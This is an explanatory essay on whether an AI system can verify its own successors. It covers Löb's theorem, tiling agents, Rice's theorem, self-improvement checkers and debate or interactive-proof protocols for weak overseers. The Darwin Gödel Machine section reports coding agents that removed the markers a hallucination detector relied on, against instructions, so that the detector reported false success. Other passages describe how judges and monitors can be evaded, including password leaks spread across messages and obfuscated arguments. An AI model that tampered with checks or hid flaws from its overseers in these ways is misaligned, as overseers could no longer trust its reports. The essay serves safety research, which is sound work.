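One way around the obstacle is for each agent to use a weaker theory than its maker. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, but the agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor of this kind. Starting with an agent whose theory combines all the numbered ones doesn't help, because its successor must use a particular one, perhaps T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and the chain of successors from there is finite.

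Each generation can also prove less mathematics than the one before, even though the aim is to build a more capable successor. For example, Goodstein's theorem is provable in T₁ but not in T₀.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe an endless series in the other direction, in which T₀ includes the principle that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ includes the same principle about T₂, and so on. In its simplest form, this series is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their numbering, so T₀ can show that raising every theory's number by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ therefore proves that its own theorems are true, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

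Adding a condition repairs the series. Each theory Tₙ may rely on the next only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Tₙ can confirm this for its own n, but it can't prove it for every later number, which it would need to do to shift its proofs up a level. Every agent can now approve a successor with no loss of strength from one generation to the next. The drawback is that T₀ proves that some number fails the condition, so the agents believe ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

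The parametric approach uses one theory for all generations, with an extra symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number. Its new axiom is that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. So if a successor B proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its creator A may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps.

This theory is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axiom has no effect, and if the theory holds when κ is n, it also holds when κ is n + 1. Developers can therefore conclude from outside that the agents are safe for any number of steps. But A itself cannot conclude this, and it is unclear what κ would mean to a real agent.

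### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts its successors too readily has a different problem. In one example, there is one agent for each day, and they all share the goal of getting a button pressed eventually. Each agent may do anything that it can prove will lead to the button being pressed. The first agent reasons that the next agent will follow the same rule, so the button will eventually be pressed, and it therefore does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

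This is the procrastination paradox. Each agent wrongly believes that someone will press the button, but none of them meets a contradiction, because no single day proves that the button will never be pressed. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant write that agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but put tasks off for ever.

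This paradox can arise with the endless series of theories but not with the series of ever weaker theories, because the agent that uses T₀ cannot rely on a successor and has to press the button itself. A deadline also prevents the paradox, as does a goal that loses value with time. For example, if pressing the button is worth 10 per cent less with each day's delay, an agent that wants the most value will press it at once.

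### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, and in 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that it does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, in which an agent can be fairly sure its conclusions are true without being certain.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz studied such self-trust in a 2013 draft, *Definability of truth in probabilistic logic*. They consider a system that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. If the system gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, it must be certain that φ's probability is between a and b.

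Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1/2". As with the program that did the opposite of the reflective oracle's forecast, any probability above or below 1/2 leads to a contradiction. So the probability must be exactly 1/2, but the system must remain uncertain whether it is 1/2 or very slightly less.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a system of this kind exists, but no program can compute its probabilities. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had not worked out how an agent could use such a system to approve a successor.

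In 2016 Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor described logical induction, a method that a program can carry out. It starts from a standard argument for using probabilities. If someone thinks that rain and no rain each have a 60 per cent chance, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each for 60 pence, with a winning bet paying £1. They pay £1.20 in total and are certain to get back £1.

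A bookmaker who can calculate faster than you do can win money from you on mathematical questions, even if you are reasonable. Logical induction therefore requires only that no betting strategy that is reasonably quick to compute can win unlimited money from a reasoner while risking a limited amount. A reasoner that meets this requirement comes to trust its later beliefs. In the long run, if it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 0.9, it gives that sentence a probability of about 0.9 or more on that supposition.

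Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (*Understanding Trust*, 2025) explain why this does not yet solve the problem of trusting successors. Such a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, and at any time it has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all its current probabilities would be far longer than any of those, so the reasoner has not already assigned a probability to its own complete set of beliefs.

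### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues say that an earlier agent trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later agent when given the chance. A property "tiles" if agents that have it are not motivated to remove it, so that it repeats over time like a tile across a floor.

An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected value, judged by the beliefs it had before it learned its present situation, can have good reason to change itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it picks red. It would do better to rewire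 itself to choose green both times.

Demski and colleagues prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself under five assumptions.

- Modifying itself has no value beyond its effect on what the agent does.
- A modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and cannot force a further modification.
- The agent's best choice in one situation is also its best choice when it considers both situations together, which rules out the problem with the buttons.
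- The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule, though it need not know what the rule will recommend.
- The agent expects the choice its rule makes to be at least as good as the best choice it can identify now.

Suppose that a robot could solder its circuits today so that it will refuse a bribe tomorrow. By the first assumption, this is worth no more than pretending to solder them and then refusing freely. The robot therefore has nothing to gain from soldering, since it expects to refuse anyway if refusing is the best choice, and soldering would make things worse if it isn't.

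This satisfies the Vingean principle, because the robot doesn't have to know what it will do tomorrow. But Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe and describe their results as mathematical sketches. They compare the fifth assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if the fifth assumption is only approximately true. If the agent's estimate is off by a small amount, a self-modification can seem better by at most that amount, because the proof does not amplify the error. The agent ends up with no reason to modify itself only if the error for every possible modification shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

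These theorems are about what the agent expects, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could meet all five assumptions and be content with a design that does harm. *Embedded Agency* also notes that an agent building a different agent has the further problem of giving it the right goals. A faces this problem if its successor is a new network.

### From proof to benchmark tests

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that searches for proofs about itself. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected score on some measure of success. The Löbian obstacle applies if the benefit of a rewrite depends on the new version acting correctly on whatever it later proves. A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to prove that most useful changes to an AI system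 are improvements.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code. The agent can edit its own instructions, tools and way of working, but the model's weights stay fixed.

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring.
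2. That agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the problems the team used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some of the gains carried over to other models. The agent developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent.

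Even without cheating, test scores can overstate how good the best agent is. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used during its search, over seven points more than on the full set. A search that keeps the highest-scoring agent will partly select for luck on the tasks it uses.

The system also found a way to cheat. Language models sometimes falsely report that they have run a tool, such as a set of software tests. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, reported that when the team asked the system to reduce this behaviour, some agents removed the markers that the team's detector relied on, despite instructions not to. The detector then reported success when the problem was still there. A Gödel machine could do the same if it measured success by the detector's report, because a proof that a change will raise the score does not show that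 the change fixes the problem.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem.

Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's test score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. Their system therefore evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench fits this finding, since two of its best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

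### Whether the obstacle matters without formal proofs

None of these working systems runs into the Löbian obstacle, because none of them requires a proof. MIRI accepted in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof-based agents the best available formal model of how to reason about a successor in general terms.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs would not give an agent much extra security. An agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but a proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about how likely various observations are. Those assumptions are arbitrary, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Similarly, an agent could prove that its successor's code never sends out a password, but the password could still leak if someone can read it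 from the successor's screen.

One argument on the other side is that small risks accumulate. If A is 99 per cent sure of its successor, and each successor is equally sure of the next, the chance that the first ten are all good is about 90 per cent. A system that modified itself a billion times would need a risk of about one in 100 billion at each step to have a 99 per cent chance of making no serious mistake. It is hard to see how testing could establish a risk that low, although a system could make fewer changes, or look for mistakes and undo them.

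The obstacle may also extend beyond formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that it arises from standard assumptions about knowledge and belief, such as the assumption that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and knows what it believes. If such an agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, just as L is a sentence about T's proofs, the usual logics become inconsistent. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. People and language models avoid the problem by failing to believe many of the consequences of their beliefs.

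Developers can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the part of a system that approves changes fixed, so that it never has to approve its own replacement. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its archive and its method of picking agents fixed in this way. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future systems could include a part that nothing else can modify and that can stop the rest. However, a fixed part doesn't improve as the rest of the system does.

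If B is a neural network, A would get stuck at step 1 of the four-step argument, before Löb's theorem matters at step 3. In step 1, A read B's code and proved that B acts only on proofs of safety. This was easy because B's developers had written that rule into the code, but nobody wrote a comparable rule into the network's trillion weights.

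## The view that no test can certify successors in general

Nobody wrote a rule for B's behaviour into its weights, so A would need a test that determines whether a finished system is safe. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no such test can give the correct answer for every program.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem implies that every semantic property of programs is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never reveals the password" is such a property, and so is "is safe" if two programs with the same outputs count as equally safe.

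The proof turns a safety test into a solution to the halting problem.

1. Suppose that a test S always halts and correctly determines whether any given program ever reveals the password.
2. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, write a new program W. Whatever input W receives, it first runs p on x and throws away the result. It then prints the password.
3. If p halts on x, W reveals the password. If p runs for ever, W never reaches its second step and reveals nothing.
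4. So S's verdict on W settles whether p halts on x, without anyone having to run W. No program can settle this for every p and x, so there is no S.

If a program that does nothing lacks the property, as with "answers every question correctly", W's second step must do something that has the property.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction, with an action that harms people in place of the password. To apply the result to a single machine, the paper assumes that a superintelligent AI could run any program it received as input and could harm people. Working out which inputs would lead the AI to cause harm is then as hard as the halting problem.

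But the machine in this argument is easy to judge, because it harms people whenever somebody gives it a suitable input. Its developers could reject it without knowing exactly which inputs those are.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputed this assumption in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Likewise, developers study particular programs, and they could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER accepts that an AI's behaviour may still be very hard to predict in practice.

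Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. Engineers can prove software correct only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues think that an AI able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work within such restrictions. That may be true, but it is a claim about what useful machines need, and Rice's theorem does not support it. They also accept that approximate tests could make the error rate as small as we like, though never zero.

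### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic checker can decide which changes to an AI system are improvements. Let p be the current system and q a proposed replacement. Each program has a true score J, which need not be computable, and q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). In their simplest case, J(q) is 1 if q halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

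The checker must always halt and either approve or reject q. It is sound if it approves only improvements, and complete if it approves every improvement. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that approves everything is complete, but no checker can be both.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Let q be a program that runs the checker on (p, q), then outputs 0 if the checker approves and 1 if it rejects. Such a q exists by Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own text. If the checker approves q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the checker is not sound. If it rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the checker is not complete.

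Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a fixed p this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific candidate that defeats the checker by running it. The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and is higher for some programs than for others.

Developers might need only one improvement from a list of proposals, rather than a verdict on every candidate. But no searcher can always find one when the list contains any, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list. That program can fill the list with copies of p, except for a candidate q at the top that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, q is a bad candidate. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has missed it.

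Letting the checker toss coins does not help. Suppose its chance of a wrong verdict is at most a third for every candidate. A program that tosses no coins could go through every possible sequence of tosses and calculate the exact chance that the checker approves a given candidate. If it approved the candidate whenever that chance was at least a half, it would never be wrong, and we already know that no such checker exists.

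Hiding the checker's code makes the bad candidate harder to build, but that candidate still exists, so a guarantee covering all candidates is still false. Hiding the code also becomes less effective over time, because whoever proposes changes can learn to predict the checker from its past verdicts. Moser and colleagues treat a checker that consults a person as outside their theorems, since a person is not a program that always halts. Consulting a person helps only if no such program could reproduce the person's verdicts.

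### A time limit and what it hides

The results change if the score counts only what a program does in its first T steps. If the searcher also considers a fixed number of proposals and allows a fixed time for generating each, it can run every candidate for T steps and return the first that beats the current system. Moser and colleagues show that, as measured by this limited score, the searcher is sound and finds an improvement whenever one is available.

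The candidate that does the opposite of the verdict is no longer a problem, because it has to run the searcher to learn the verdict. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

However, the limited score can keep rising while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of versions in which each answers one more task quickly than the last but also gets one more wrong. With ten tasks, the chain looks like this.

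| Version | Right, in time | Right, but too late | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The checker uses only the first column of answers, and by that measure it is right to approve every change. After five changes, the system's true score has fallen by half.

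None of these versions consults the checker or tries to fool it. A single test with a longer time limit would expose the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the process that proposes changes adapted to the schedule of those longer tests.

### Changing systems and towers of supervisors

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that the difficulty returns whenever a system modifies itself. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns any program's text into its successor's. He then asks whether a program can determine, for every starting program, whether the successor will be safe if and only if the original is.

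For a large class of rules that turn a program into its successor, no program can decide in every case whether the two have the same safety status. Under these rules, the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's. Each rule also makes at least one safe program unsafe but keeps safe at least one program that never outputs anything unsafe. Whether a program has the same safety status as its successor therefore depends only on the program's behaviour, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, so Rice's theorem applies.

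Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify that a safe system will stay safe unless the system has stopped changing what it does. His theorem does not establish this. In his example, "safe" means halting on every input, and a rule replaces each program with one that halts on no input except possibly 0. No safe program has a safe successor under this rule, so a checker that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every safe program. The question is undecidable only because the theorem also covers programs that were already unsafe.

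Other rules do support his conclusion. Under one such rule, with "safe" meaning the same as before, the successor runs the original program on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts once the original outputs a 1. Suppose the original program, given n, outputs 1 if the machine Antihydra halts within n steps and 0 if it doesn't. This program halts on every input, but its successor halts only if Antihydra does, and nobody knows whether it does. Any other machine could take Antihydra's place, so no checker can handle every such case. Developers who control the rule could avoid one like this.

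Gumbau Mezquita argues that we can't certify an AI by having a second AI supervise it, a third supervise the second, and so on. A supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do must itself be a general AI, so its own reliability is just as hard to certify. Adding more supervisors always leaves the last one uncertified. A weaker supervisor can inspect only part of the AI's behaviour, and the AI may misbehave in the part the supervisor never sees.

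The theorem about towers assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself, but developers could freeze a supervisor, just as the part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that picks agents is frozen. The argument about weaker supervisors assumes that they judge a system only by its outputs on a limited set of inputs. A system that passes every such test can still fail on the next input. But a supervisor that reads the program's text can sometimes do better, for example by noticing that the last step doubles a whole number, so every output is even.

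### Building systems that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude from Rice's theorem that developers should build AI from parts proved safe, combined only in ways proved to keep the result safe, instead of testing an arbitrary finished system. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), argues that such systems should also always reach a final state.

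Each layer of a typical neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never finish, nor might an agent that calls the model repeatedly. A counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system an objective in which the penalty for running past its deadline is larger than anything it could gain by continuing.

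As they acknowledge, a system that always halts can still be unsafe. Their more direct proposal is a filter in which a second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If both programs always halt, every final output is one the judge accepts, whatever the network inside is like.

This moves the difficulty to writing the judge, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical problem. A judge that sees one output at a time could also approve an agent that reveals a password one letter per message. The judge would have to examine an agent's whole sequence of actions and understand their combined effect.

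### Decidable but out of reach

If B halts on every input and the set of inputs is finite, whether B is safe is decidable, because a checker can try them all. But B has far too many possible inputs to do this in practice, about 10^4699 even at a length of a thousand units.

Limiting a device's memory also makes it possible in principle to decide whether it halts. A device with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so without further input it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A checker can find out which by running two copies, one at twice the speed of the other, until one halts or both reach the same state at the same moment. This needs only about twice the device's memory, although Melo and colleagues write that judging a finite computer takes a much bigger one. The obstacle is time, since a device with just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states,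 far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

There may be faster methods for particular systems and properties, as there were for Rule 146. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a faster general method is unlikely, because the hardest cases are at least as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Most computer scientists expect that some of these problems have no fast solution, though nobody has proved it. Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions. Because that number is finite, a program could in principle compute whether White can force a win, but nobody can search all the positions.

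He also replies to Melo and colleagues that a system that modifies itself could take many forms, so a guarantee has to cover every finite configuration it might reach. In 1950 the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. So a question that is decidable for each finite system separately may be undecidable for all of them together.

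This answer holds only if the system's size has no limit. If its developers cap its memory, it can reach only finitely many configurations, so the question is again decidable, though probably impractical to settle. The answer also does not affect the filter, which never has to determine what the network inside would do.

### Rejecting some good programs

Programmers routinely rely on incomplete checkers. Many programming languages have a type checker, which reads a program before it runs and rejects it if it might, for example, try to multiply two words together. It may reject a program in which the faulty line would never run, and the programmer then rewrites the line. If the type checker is sound, any program that passes is free of this kind of error.

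A checker can reject many harmless programs without excluding any harmless behaviour. Suppose that a program is harmless if it outputs only even numbers, and that a checker approves exactly those programs whose last step doubles a whole number. It rejects a program that just prints 4, but approves one that doubles 2 and prints the result. Every harmless program has an approved equivalent, which halves the original result and then doubles it.

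For some properties, such as halting on every input, a sound checker must also exclude some acceptable behaviours entirely, by rejecting every program that has them. Suppose a checker approved only programs that halt on every input, and every such program had the same outputs as at least one approved program. We could list the approved programs and write a new one that, given n, runs the nth program on n and adds 1 to the result. The new program halts on every input, but its output on n always differs from the nth program's. No approved program has the same outputs as the new one, which contradicts the supposition.

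A checker can also require each proposed change to come with a proof that it is safe, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues point out that such a checker is sound if its proof system is sound, but that it must miss infinitely many real improvements under their simple score. This limit matters only if the missed improvements include ones that developers need.

Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) applies this idea to programs that can rewrite their own interpreter, the program that reads and carries out their instructions. A person or a language model proposes a change with a proof, and a small trusted program checks the proof. In her example, every change must preserve the results of existing valid expressions.

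One proposed change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) equals 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. The system accepts this change because there is a proof that it preserves old results, such as (+ 1 2) equaling 3. Another change would double every numerical result. The system rejects it because no such proof exists. The system can also change its conditions for accepting changes, but only if a checker one level up approves.

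Amin's system can therefore keep changing what it does while a stated property stays certified, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that the system has given up some freedom to modify itself, and he lists proof-carrying changes among the practical compromises. The program that checks the proofs also has to stay fixed, or the Löbian obstacle may arise when the system tries to replace it.

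Developers can use statistics when no proof is available. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from a group at JP Morgan Chase, describes an agent that may change a small adapter and the software around a fixed language model. Each change has to pass a statistical test, and the total chance of error across all the tests is capped. With a cap of 5 per cent, for example, the first test could use 2.5 per cent, the next 1.25 per cent, and so on. However many changes the agent tried, the chance of ever accepting one that fails the standard would stay below 5 per cent. The tests also remain valid if the agent looks at the results after every trial, whereas with an ordinary test, repeated looks would raise the chance of accepting a change that fails the standard.

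This guarantee is weaker than a proof. It covers only the kind of situations that the tests sample, and it assumes conditions that can fail when the agent generates its own data or influences its own evaluation. If those conditions fail, the guarantee may still hold, but this can't be assumed. In trials on 52 software problems, the full system solved 28 with one base model and 34 with another, compared with 24 and 29 for a control version. These were single runs, so chance could account for the differences.

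### Whether B is an arbitrary program

CSER's reply to Alfonseca and colleagues fits software that people write line by line. B's developers chose its architecture and training data, but training selected the program from all those that a trillion weights can express. If A's verdicts influenced the training, B may depend on them. This can happen even if B contains no copy of A, because training strengthens whatever A approves, whether or not it is what the developers wanted.

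B is still not an arbitrary program of the kind Rice's theorem covers. Its network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, and its developers can limit how many words it reads and writes. With such a limit, a program could in principle settle any exact question about B's outputs, though perhaps not in a useful amount of time.

Showing that nobody can certify a capable successor would require the further premise that a capable system must be able to run any program, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume, or must modify itself without restriction, as Gumbau Mezquita assumes. Neither premise is a theorem. Showing that certification is possible would require an exact definition of "safe" and a sound checker that approves at least one system as capable as B. Type checkers have both for the errors they rule out, but none of these proposals provides either for a trained network of B's size.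 Amin's design leaves the hard task of finding a proof to whoever proposes the change, so B could do it, and may be better at it than A.

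## The view that a weaker checker can check a stronger system

If B can supply a proof about itself, A only has to check it, and checking an answer often takes much less work than producing it. Some researchers therefore think a weak checker could oversee a much stronger system. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind, but only for some claims, and "B is safe" may not be one of them.

### Checking a multiplication

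Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To find one entry of the product XY, a computer multiplies a row of X by a column of Y entry by entry and adds the results. If both matrices have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the usual method takes a trillion (10,000³) multiplications.

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a quick test of whether a table Z really is the product XY.

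1. Toss a coin for each column of Z and write the results as a list r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply Y by r, which gives a new list, and multiply X by that list.
3. Multiply Z by r, and reject Z if the result differs from that of step 2.

The test multiplies a table by a list three times, which takes 300 million multiplications in all. It never rejects a correct Z.

For example, let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let Y have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose someone claims that the last entry is 51. If r is (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the test catches the mistake. It also catches it if r is (1, 1), but not if r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), because the second column, which contains the mistake, is then multiplied by 0.

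The test catches any wrong Z at least half the time. If an entry of Z is wrong, turning over the coin for its column changes the gap between the two results, whatever the other coins show, so the gap can't be zero for both heads and tails. After 20 rounds with fresh coins, the chance that a wrong Z has passed every round is at most 1 in 2^20, about one in a million. The 20 rounds take 6 billion multiplications, less than 1 per cent of a trillion. But whoever supplies Z must not know the coins in advance, or they could put all the errors in columns that r ignores.

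A could use this test to check whether a computer had run B's network correctly, but not whether B's objective is the right one.

### From short proofs to conversations

A Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problem. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution is an NP problem for grids of any size, because a completed grid is a certificate.

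Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. Most also believe that "no" answers to some of these problems have no certificate. To show that a large puzzle has no solution, there may be no method much better than trying every possible way to fill it in.

A checker can do more if it may ask questions. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a prover who has unlimited computing power but may be lying. The checker must accept true claims from an honest prover and almost always reject false claims, whatever the prover does.

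The sum-check protocol does this for claims about how many solutions a problem has. Suppose x, y and z can each be 0 or 1, and a solution needs z to be 1 and at least one of x and y to be 1. The formula (x + y − xy)z equals 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all eight combinations is the number of solutions. The sum is 3, but a dishonest prover claims it is 4. To keep the numbers small, the prover and the checker replace every result with its remainder after division by the prime 101.

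1. The checker asks for the total with x left open, as a formula in x alone. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1. These add up to 3, so the prover can't send it. It sends 2x + 1 instead, which gives 1 and 3.
2. The checker confirms that 1 + 3 = 4. It then picks a random value for x from 0 to 100, say 37.
3. The prover's formula gives 75 for this value, and the true formula gives 38. The prover must now defend the claim that the four remaining combinations of y and z add up to 75 when x is 37, which is also false.

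Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 values the checker could pick. Each round removes one variable. After three rounds, the checker evaluates the original formula at one point and compares the result with the prover's last claim. The chance that the lie goes undetected is at most 3 in 101, and a larger prime would make it negligible. With 100 variables there would be more than 10^30 combinations, but the protocol would take only 100 rounds.

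The prover can use the same protocol to show that the number of solutions is zero. A conversation can therefore establish that no solution exists, even when no certificate for this is known. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs and PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

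So A could in principle check the claim that B never reveals a password on any input a thousand units long, if the claim is defined exactly. But a prover that followed the sum-check protocol directly would have to add up results for about 10^4699 inputs, which no physical system can do.

Many claims about an AI's work also depend on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract written by a language model, where a person must judge whether each passage is acceptable. Theorists treat such a person as an oracle, which programs can consult but can't look inside. Shamir's method requires looking inside the computation, and other researchers later showed that no interactive proof with a single prover works for every computation that consults an oracle.

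Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change. The checker can then rely on random samples. If the contract counts as bad only when at least 5 per cent of its passages are bad, a checker who reads 100 random passages will miss a bad contract at most about 0.6 per cent of the time, since 0.95^100 is about 0.006. But a single bad clause can ruin a contract, and the checker would then have to find that clause.

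### Two debaters and a judge

Debate avoids the problem with human judgement by adding a second prover. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train and supervise AI systems. Two strong systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, which could be a person or a system like A.

For example, suppose Alice has written a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one of her functions gives a wrong answer for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing its calculation, and Bob objects to a step that relies on a standard library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check the version and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program.

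Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE with a judge who works in polynomial time, even when the answer depends on an oracle. The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the computation has a trillion steps, Bob's message takes 40 bits. The judge reads 43 bits in total, which are Bob's message, the claimed result of that step and its two inputs.

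These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the opponent's mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated-argument problem, which can arise without this assumption. The dishonest debater can give a long argument that both sides know must contain a flaw, but neither can find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate how a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in an argument. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test tells Bob that the number isn't prime, but not what its factors are. Alice splits the numbers from 2 to 10^300 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to choose one range to dispute, Alice splits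 that into ten, and so on. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, so Bob would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row. The judge can't rule for Bob just because he insists there is a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 to avoid this. Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so she has no unexamined ranges to hide a flaw in. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation, and the judge may need to answer only one question. The drawback, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, is that the version a person could judge may be too long for an AI to write out, even when there is a short version that another AI could judge.

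In prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, Alice again breaks a problem into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob's estimates were and whether she was right about them being too high or too low.

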